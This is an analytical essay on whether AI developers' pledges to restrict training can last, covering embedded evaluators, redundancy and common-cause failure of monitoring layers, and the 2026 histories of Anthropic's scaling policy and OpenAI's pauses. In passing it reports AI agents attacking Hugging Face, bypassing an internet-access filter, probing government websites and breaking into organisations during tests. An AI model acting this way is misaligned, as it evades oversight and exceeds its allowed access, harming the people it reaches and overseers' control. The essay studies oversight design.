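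| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's proposal | Four months |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe METR's access. Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture from METR's reports. METR can say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. SecureBio, for example, conducts narrower reviews of biological risks and needs permission to publish them.

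Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describe Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, which is valuable because readers could otherwise mistake a finding about one model over a few months for a judgment of the whole company.

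In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He is right on the published terms, because OpenAI chooses which of its staff the evaluators can talk to, a restriction that employees would not normally face.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that they must not receive any funding from it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Evaluators can also depend on a company for access, and one that built its reputation on privileged access might hesitate to publish something that could end that access.

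It is less clear who could dismiss the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. A company that grants access voluntarily can presumably withdraw it, unless a contract or law prevents this. Instead of dismissing Apollo, OpenAI could decline to renew the four-month pilot. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that such auditing would remain "company-controlled" until the companies settled and published their measures.

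By December 2026, METR had started work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements for a first phase. Apollo had not announced a starting date when the pilot became public. Even if the pilot began that day, it would run until mid-March 2027.

OpenAI's four evaluators also provide less redundancy than their number suggests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will look for models that covertly resist their developers and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Their work overlaps in places, but many failures will be within the scope of only one evaluator, and for those the other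 three add nothing in the formula for combined detection. METR also works at both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both.

None of these four assignments is to enforce a limit on training scale. METR's team at Anthropic might well notice a training run that broke such a limit, but its six members can read only part of what a large laboratory produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made this objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

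### From an alarm to a halt

Since d includes only breaches that somebody stops, a monitor that sees a breach and tells nobody adds nothing to d. A monitor also adds little if it reports to people who cannot or will not act.

Suppose the example's two monitors detect 75% of breaches, report 80% of those in time, and get the training stopped in half of the reported cases (all illustrative figures). The effective value of d is then 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 30%. Deterring a breach worth 100 requires a d of 59%. Adding monitors would not be enough, because even perfect detection would raise d only to 40%. But if every timely report led to a halt, the original two monitors would achieve 60%, which is just enough.

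So far, embedded evaluators have mainly gained the power to publish. Publishing can lead to action if someone else has authority over the company. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit may increase the penalty for a breach, but it will usually come too late to stop one, as will a report published months after a training run. In Holland & Knight's account of Amodei's plan, evaluators would report incidents in real time, which would help more if the reports went to someone who could order a halt.

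Giving monitors that power makes false alarms more harmful, so the response should depend on the strength of the evidence. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations, then possibly moving to more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. In the example, an alarm from any one of the three monitors could trigger an immediate inspection, and training would pause only if a second monitor agreed or the inspectors found a breach. The developer would face an unnecessary inspection in about one quiet year in seven, but two monitors would agree on a false alarm in fewer than one in 100 quiet years.

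The developer could still escape by dismissing the monitors before it started training. The pledge should therefore require the same seven votes and six-month wait for dismissal as for revocation. It could also treat a refusal to admit the monitors as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume a violation when a state will not cooperate.

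## When does one failed layer bring down the whole stack?

The developer's pledge depends on a voting rule, a timelock and two monitors. Whether it survives the loss of one of them depends on how they fit together. A parallel system fails only if every part fails, while a series system fails as soon as any one part does.

### The same layers in two arrangements

The political scientist Jonathan Bendor described a car with several separate brake circuits. The circuits form a parallel system because any one of them can stop the car. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his calculation that if each circuit has a one-in-ten chance of failing, independently of the others, two circuits will both fail one time in 100 and three will all fail one time in 1,000.

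The steps from detecting a breach to halting the training run form a series system, which fails if any one step fails. The breach succeeds if the monitors miss it or report it too late, or if nobody stops the run.

Let q₁, q₂, …, qₙ be the layers' chances of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that the whole system fails is

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ for a parallel system, and

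1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ) for a series system.

If three layers each have a 10% chance of failing in a year, the parallel system fails in 0.1% of years and the series system in 27.1%. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality would cut the parallel system's failure rate to 0.01% but raise the series system's to 34.4%. The 10% figure is illustrative, as are the probabilities in the example below.

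### Failures with a shared cause

In practice, several layers can fail through one shared cause, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, a buyer who took over the company could replace the directors, stop paying the monitors and dismiss the arbitrator in the same week.

If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, that cause strikes in 1% of years. The three layers can also fail separately in the same year, but this adds less than 0.1 percentage points. The parallel system now fails in about 1.1% of years, roughly 11 times as often as before.

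A fourth layer exposed to the same cause would barely help, because it would fail along with the others in that 1% of years, so the total could not fall below 1%. Halving the shared fraction to a twentieth would cut the total to 0.6%. A developer with three layers may therefore gain more from making them more independent than from adding a fourth.

Shared causes slightly lower a series system's chance of failure, from 27.1% to 25.6%, because a single event can cause layer failures that might otherwise have come from separate events in different years.

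### Repairing a layer before the next one fails

The calculations so far start each year with all layers in working order. Over a longer period, the result depends heavily on whether anyone repairs the layers that fail.

| Arrangement of three layers | Chance of failure in one year | Chance of failure within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All must fail; repairs every year | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| All must fail; repairs every year; a tenth of failures shared | 1.1% | 10.2% |
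| All must fail; no repairs | 0.1% | 27.6% |
| Any one failure is enough | 27.1% | 95.8% |

Without repairs, each layer has a 65% chance of failing within ten years, so the chance that all three fail and the restriction falls is the cube of that, about 27.6%. The restriction would still be standing 72% of the time, but all three layers would be working only 4% of the time. Outsiders would usually see a pledge that had held for a decade, even though few working layers remained to hold it for another year. Repairs every two years would reduce the chance of the restriction falling within ten years to 3.4%.

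Somebody has to notice that a layer has failed before it can be repaired. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists unnoticed failures among the drawbacks of parallel parts, since the system keeps working when one part fails. Brooker (2019), writing about computer networks, adds that different parts of a system often disagree about which of them are healthy. If a monitor reports nothing, the developer may be honest, or the monitor may have lost its access months ago. Occasionally staging a harmless breach, known only to the people running the test, would help distinguish the two cases.

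The developer's board may also be reluctant to repair a failed layer. If a monitor resigned, the board could weaken the pledge without a vote by leaving the post vacant. A rule could require the developer to pause its largest training runs if a vacancy lasted longer than, say, 60 days, so that the developer would lose something by delaying.

Slow decay of this kind is easy to underestimate. In an interview with Stanford News (2017), the political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that events that are unlikely on any given day become likely over time. He said that every branch of the American armed forces has had a spy, a dangerous leaker or a terrorist in its ranks.

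### Counting the routes out

The developer's pledge combines the two arrangements. A route is one way the restriction can end. It opens only if all the layers guarding it fail, so those layers form a parallel system. The restriction ends if any route opens, so the routes together form a series system.

| Route | What has to happen | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Formal revocation | Seven of nine directors vote for it (2.5%), and nothing stops it during the timelock (50%) | 1.25% |
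| Secret breach | The developer attempts one (5%), and both monitors miss it (25%) | 1.25% |
| Reinterpretation | A simple majority adopts a reading that empties the pledge of meaning | 5% |
| Any of the three | | 7.4% |

The total chance of failure is 1 − 0.9875 × 0.9875 × 0.95, or about 7.4% a year. Over ten years, that amounts to 53%, although two of the three routes look well guarded.

Suppose the board tries to strengthen the pledge by requiring all nine votes to revoke it. With independent directors, revocation becomes almost impossible, but the total yearly risk falls only to 6.2%. If the board instead sends disputes about the pledge's meaning to an outside arbitrator, and this cuts the chance of a damaging reinterpretation to 0.5%, the total falls to 3.0%. Over ten years, the first reform reduces the risk from 53% to 47%, and the second to 26%.

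Unanimity might achieve even less than this, because directors who can no longer revoke the pledge may look for a convenient reading of it instead. If every blocked revocation led to a reinterpretation, the total would go back to 7.4%.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- directors decide independently of one another
- the two monitors miss breaches for unrelated reasons
- somebody stops every breach that a monitor detects
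- the routes open independently, with the same chances every year
- no other route exists.

Which reform is better depends on the first assumption. The shared pressure on directors described earlier makes revocation about six times as likely, which raises the yearly total to 13.3%. Unanimity then lowers it to 7.4%, while the arbitrator lowers it only to 9.2%. A board that wrongly believed its directors were independent would choose the arbitrator first, even though unanimity would reduce the total more.

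The monitoring assumptions matter less here. If the monitors always missed the same breaches, the total would be 8.5% instead of 7.4%. If only 30% of breaches led to a halt, as in the earlier calculation about alarms, it would be 9.5%.

Dependence between whole routes does little harm compared with a single cause that defeats several layers on the same route. If all three routes could open only in the same one year out of five, with their average chances unchanged, the total chance of the restriction ending would fall slightly, to 6.8%, because two routes would sometimes open in the same year and a restriction can end only once.

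An overlooked escape route can matter more than any of this. If the board could also move its training to a subsidiary that the pledge does not cover, with a 3% chance of this each year, the total chance of escape would be 10.1%. The developer would gain more from finding and closing that route than from making revocation impossible.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software is well suited to testing the assumption that failures are independent, because researchers can run a program millions of times and count its failures. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The system should be very reliable if different programmers make different mistakes.

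In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether an imaginary missile defence system should launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. They then ran every program on another million tests and compared its results with those of a program they had already checked thoroughly.

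The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. The published figures imply that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

Similar teaching does not seem to explain the shared failures, because programs from both universities failed on the same tests. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which isn't true at a computer's limited precision. Two programs contained the same mistake in geometry, which caused 231 failures in one and 37 in the other. The first program failed every time the second did, so using it as a backup would not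 have prevented any of those 37 failures.

One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Similarly, a large AI training run disguised as several ordinary ones might confuse every monitor at once, even if the monitors worked independently.

But the extra versions still helped. According to the experiment's published counts, the average program failed on 702 of the million tests, while two programs picked at random would both fail on about 13. Adding a second program made failure 54 times less likely, far short of the roughly 1,900 times that an engineer who assumed independent failures would have expected.

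Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, and the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing a program, so people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program. A monitor might likewise run 20 AI reviewers over a developer's records for little more than the price of one. If all 20 were copies of the same model, they would probably share more blind spots than the 27 students did, so their agreement would be weaker evidence.

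### When a safeguard causes the failure

Sometimes the shared cause is one of the safeguards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

Sagan explained part of the danger with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street reprints. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. He assumed, for illustration, that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines too. If each engine also had a 10% chance of failing (chosen to match the layers above, and far too high for a real aircraft), a plane with one engine would be lost 10% of the time. A second engine would reduce that to 8.2%, but a third would raise it to 11.5%, higher than with one engine. Sagan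 reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave its 777 two engines instead of three or more.

This is worse than the earlier case of the company's sale, because each additional engine adds its own risk of fire, whereas the number of layers didn't affect the chance of a sale. A third monitor could add a similar risk to the developer's pledge. If that monitor leaked the developer's trade secrets or made a false accusation in public, the board would have an excuse to dismiss all three monitors.

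A Cold War example shows how hard such connections are to foresee. The United States depended on a radar station at Thule in Greenland to warn of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders would not know whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had failed, so the air force kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to check. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), which takes the story from one of Sagan's books, recounts that the bomber crashed about seven miles from the station. If it had hit the radar, the backup would have destroyed the station it was there to check, and commanders might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun.

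Adding guards also adds people who could help an attacker. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

Sagan's second concern was social shirking. Unlike engines, people may pay less attention when they know somebody else is on watch. In the developer's case, shirking would have to be severe, cutting each monitor's catch rate from 50% of breaches to 29%, before two monitors did no better than one attentive monitor.

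He also worried about overconfidence, citing the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. A joint in one of its booster rockets had two rubber seals, the second as a backup to the first. The night before the launch, engineers feared that cold weather would stiffen the first seal. Four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer had supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold affected both seals, and the shuttle broke apart.

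Other accounts of *Challenger* put more weight on pressure to launch, or on an engineering culture that had come to accept warning signs as normal. Sagan's reading is narrower, but it describes a mistake a developer could easily make. A board that knows it has three monitors might approve a riskier training run than it would with one, without asking whether all three would miss this new kind of run.

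### The case for more layers, if they differ

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that Sagan had shown how extra guards could do harm, but not how often they do. No public data existed on the strength of the effects Sagan described. Bunn changed one assumption to show how much depended on such assumptions.

In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each additional guard. The table shows the whole force's effectiveness under each rule, assuming guards otherwise succeed or fail independently.

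| Number of guards | Subtract 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's rule, six guards are useless. Bunn doubted this because many sites worldwide employ large guard forces. Under the other two rules, the third guard still helps, and later guards make little difference.

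Extra people can also make each person more effective. A larger force may stand its ground when a few guards would run away because they expected to lose. With enough staff, a site can require two people to be present for any critical task, so that a traitor can't act alone. One traitor could be disastrous among five guards facing three attackers, but probably not among 20. Bunn still agreed with Sagan that having more guards is little proof that a site is secure, and he added other dangers, such as hurried background checks and tired guards working overtime.

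Ghaffarzadegan tried to settle part of the argument with a computer simulation. Adding guards eventually made the simulated site less secure through infiltration, and shirking made this worse, but overconfidence alone did not reduce security. The simulation assumed that the site's capacity to supervise guards stayed constant as their number grew. This assumption makes the infiltration result less surprising and suggests expanding supervision along with the force as a remedy.

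Bunn preferred to test how a security force's size affects its performance, and he suggested using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, in which people with harmless weapons try to break in. The developer could test its two monitors in a similar way. If each misses 20 of 40 staged breaches for unrelated reasons, about ten should get past both. If 18 get past both, the monitors are probably failing for the same reason.

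Such trials work only because the monitors fail often. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when they must be extremely rare. A developer might claim that all its layers will fail together only once in 1,000 years, but nobody could run enough trials to confirm that. The claim would rest on an argument about how the layers work, and one overlooked connection between them could make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten or more.

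Knight and Leveson drew a practical lesson from hardware design. Engineers look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. The table below applies this lesson to the example.

| Shared cause | Layers it could defeat | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer takes over the company | Directors and monitors | Pay the monitors from a fund that the buyer cannot control |
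| Both monitors rely on one power meter | Both monitors | Have one of them interview staff instead |
| A boom in demand for larger models | Directors and shareholders | Give some votes to people with no stake in the profits |
| A government orders training to resume | Possibly every layer | Hold part of the penalty deposit in another country |

The last remedy, a deposit abroad, is the weakest. It might make obeying the government expensive for the developer, but a company can rarely defy its own government for long. Companies that want protection against government pressure would need a restriction that also binds the government.

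Designers can also decide in advance what happens when a layer fails. In the 1980s, Swedish railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if the programs gave different results, the signals turned red. A pledge could likewise forbid training above the limit whenever a monitor loses access, until access is restored. The failure would then block such training instead of allowing it, although innocent faults would sometimes cause delays.

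### Two thefts from layered systems

Cryptocurrency projects use many of the same devices as the developer, with large sums at stake and attackers who can strike at any time. In 2022, thieves robbed two projects that each had a supermajority or multiple-approval rule.

| Layer | Beanstalk, April 2022 | Ronin, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Two-thirds of the votes for an emergency change | Five of nine approvers for any withdrawal |
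| Delay or review | 24 hours from the proposal, but none after the vote | No human review of large withdrawals |
| Monitoring | Developers could see the proposal but did not recognise an attack | No proper tracking of large outflows |

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to keep a stable value, and let holders of its voting tokens change the rules. An attacker made an emergency proposal to send themselves the project's funds, and passed it with borrowed votes. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) put the theft at about $77 million.

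The voting threshold failed because the system counted votes that the attacker held only briefly. The project's leaders acknowledged this fault, according to The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack*. Two-thirds was a high threshold, but reaching it did not show that two-thirds of the project's long-term supporters agreed.

The 24-hour delay described in Halborn's *Explained* gave people a chance to object, but it came before the attacker had the votes. Sigma Prime points out that there was no wait between the emergency vote and its execution. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Beanstalk's developers had seen the proposal and found it strange, but hadn't realised what it would do. By the time the result was clear, the money had gone. The AI developer's six-month timelock begins after the vote, so outsiders would at least know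 what they were responding to.

Beanstalk had also hired a security firm to audit its software. The firm said its audit predated the flaw, but the developers disputed this. If the firm was right, the audit covered a version of the software that was no longer in use. Similarly, an evaluator's approval of an AI developer's safeguards in January could be out of date by July if the safeguards have changed.

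The theft from Ronin, a network that served the online game *Axie Infinity*, was possible because its approvals were less separate than they looked. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine approvers, and the game's maker, Sky Mavis, controlled four of them. In November 2021, a player organisation that controlled another approver let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, to help with a surge of users. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that this arrangement ended in December but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022, an attacker got into Sky Mavis's systems through a single employee, obtained all five approvals, and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-backed currency. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later.

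By a rough calculation, concentrating the approvals made a theft far more likely. Suppose that each separate holder has a 10% chance of being compromised by an attacker (again illustrative). With nine separate holders, the attacker has a 0.09% chance of obtaining five approvals. With one company holding four, the chance is 4.1%, about 46 times as high, and the forgotten permission raises it to 10%.

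The permission was also a failed layer that nobody repaired. Withdrawals kept working normally for three months, so nothing drew attention to it. A similar problem could arise if a developer offered to maintain a monitor's equipment during a busy period and kept its access afterwards. Temporary permissions should expire automatically unless somebody renews them.

Ronin increased its approvers from nine to 11 soon after the theft. It planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. More approvers would help only if different people controlled them. Ronin also planned to require human involvement in withdrawals as large as the stolen ones, which would add a different kind of layer.

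Beanstalk gave a group of trusted signers the job of carrying out votes. Beanstalk Farms (2022) explained that the signers would check that each proposal did what it claimed, but would not make decisions themselves. The group was to have nine members, any five of whom could act. An attacker now has to win a vote and also deceive or corrupt five signers, so the two layers are in parallel against theft. They are in series for an honest change, which fails if either the voters or the signers withhold their approval. If each signer were independently unavailable 10% of the time, an honest change would lack the five signers it needs only 0.09% of the time. If all nine had to approve, it would be blocked 61% of the time.

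## What has held AI developers to their own restrictions so far?

AI developers have protected their promises much less carefully than the developer in the example. None of the promises in the table required a supermajority vote or a waiting period before a company could drop it.

| Promise | Who could lift it | Wait before lifting | Outside monitor | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
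| White House commitments, 2023: tests, security and disclosure | Each company | None | None | None stated | Companies met about half of a scoring rubric in 2025 |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Yearly review of procedure from 2024 | None stated | Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in February 2026 |
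| OpenAI's pauses, July to September 2026: stop some training | OpenAI | None | None reported | None stated | OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, then paused more widely in September |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026: internal controls and audits | Each company | None reported | An auditor that the company chooses | None stated, but regulators might act | Too new to judge |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026: no initial training of its next model | Anthropic | None | METR has access inside the company | None stated | In force until January at the earliest |

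The two sets of promises to the White House hardly limit AI work, because they mostly concern tests, controls and disclosure. The other three are full restrictions, and Anthropic's scaling policy has the longest history.

### How Anthropic's pause pledge became conditional

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels for more capable models, and was loosely modelled on the American government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* singled out the company's commitment to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the level it had reached. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm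 without adequate safeguards.

The pledge led Anthropic to develop filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, in order to meet the third level, ASL-3. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. But Anthropic could meet the requirements at a reasonable cost, so this did not test whether the company would stop if it fell short.

Anthropic had meanwhile been loosening some details of its policy. Anthropic (2026) lists several small lapses in the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the deadline to six months, arguing that the shorter one produced rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, it widened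 the group of insiders whom the standard did not have to stop. Both changes may have been sensible, but the company made each one when the stricter wording had begun to matter.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to write the measures for ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. The 2024 version of its policy redefined the levels, and in February 2026 the company described those above ASL-3 as still largely undefined. On 10 February, two weeks before it replaced the policy, it concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

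Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
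| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs |

Neither rule applies in a close race with at least one careless rival. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this may be the usual case. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead and whether its competitors are careful.

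Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, but that was weak evidence of real danger. By the time a slower laboratory study ended, more powerful models were available. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company acting alone might be unable to provide some safeguards for the higher levels. RAND had described its strictest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

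A worry about rivals lay behind these reasons. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

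Whether or not this justified dropping the pledge, very little prevented it. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Version 3.0 took effect the day Anthropic announced it. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, so Anthropic might not need a board vote to adopt an interpretation that suits it.

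### A mast without ropes

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that the company was binding itself so that it could not back out later, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

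A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. They had contrasted it with vaguer promises and encouraged him to hold Anthropic to it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also say the old policy contained a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded all AI companies' safety commitments were worthless.

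Both sides can be right. The company followed its own procedure, so the change was a revocation rather than a secret breach. But outsiders had relied on what staff told them, and the amendment clause protected them much less than the staff's words implied. The clause on changing a pledge is worth reading before deciding whether to trust it.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy. In April 2026 it clarified that the threshold for AI research means doubling the overall rate of progress, not just researchers' productivity. It also stated more plainly that it can pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month it strengthened oversight by letting the Trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. By 8 July Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the ninth published version in less than three years. The company does record these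 changes publicly, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on them.

The policy still has some force. In November Anthropic announced that it had activated part of it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. But the company's roadmap of safety goals consists of public targets, which it expressly distinguishes from hard commitments. Anthropic reports whether it meets them, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the wording of old goals. In October, for instance, the company announced that it had met a January 2027 target for testing its safeguards almost three months early. The only consequence of missing a target would be some embarrassment.

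### OpenAI stops, restarts and stops again

OpenAI paused work several times in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Holland & Knight, it paused some training, slowed its broader development and stopped work on its next model, Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (7 August 2026) reported a narrower pause on Astra, which applied to internal work that did not meet stronger controls.

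On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing Astra to selected customers six days after restarting that run.

The new controls did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents in which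 OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' safety concerns, an incident listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer will stop profitable work after a serious failure, but much weaker evidence that it can commit itself to stay stopped. OpenAI chose what to pause and for how long, and it promised to resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The managers who wanted the next model therefore also decided when the safeguards were good enough. Staying stopped would not have recovered the weeks already lost, so those weeks gave OpenAI no reason to avoid restarting in September.

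### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer, after discovering that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. The company will extend the delay if progress is too slow. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced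 AI models to improve safety*.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were due to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

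A sceptical newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training or will see the new one. It adds that the company first disclosed the delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, in its share prospectus of 26 October, and later presented it to the public as safety leadership. The prospectus makes the delay more believable, since a false statement in one can bring legal trouble. METR's team inside the company might also be able to confirm when training starts, though it could not prevent training from starting.

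The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so it is impossible to tell how much the essay contributed, but investors did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster. If investors reward short pauses, reputation may help sustain them, but they might react very differently to a year-long pause.

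Anthropic also adopted a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into more capable successors, although it may use it for safety work. This resembles a timelock, but the delay applies to using the model, not to changing the rule, so management could abolish the rule before the 14 days are over. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer.

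Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The pauses of 2026 are all evidence of willingness, which public pressure may have strengthened. On 12 September, after the leaders of several AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, the investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that they wanted regulation to protect their own position (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A company that has publicly accepted such a dare loses face by going back on it, but nobody can say how long that will deter it.

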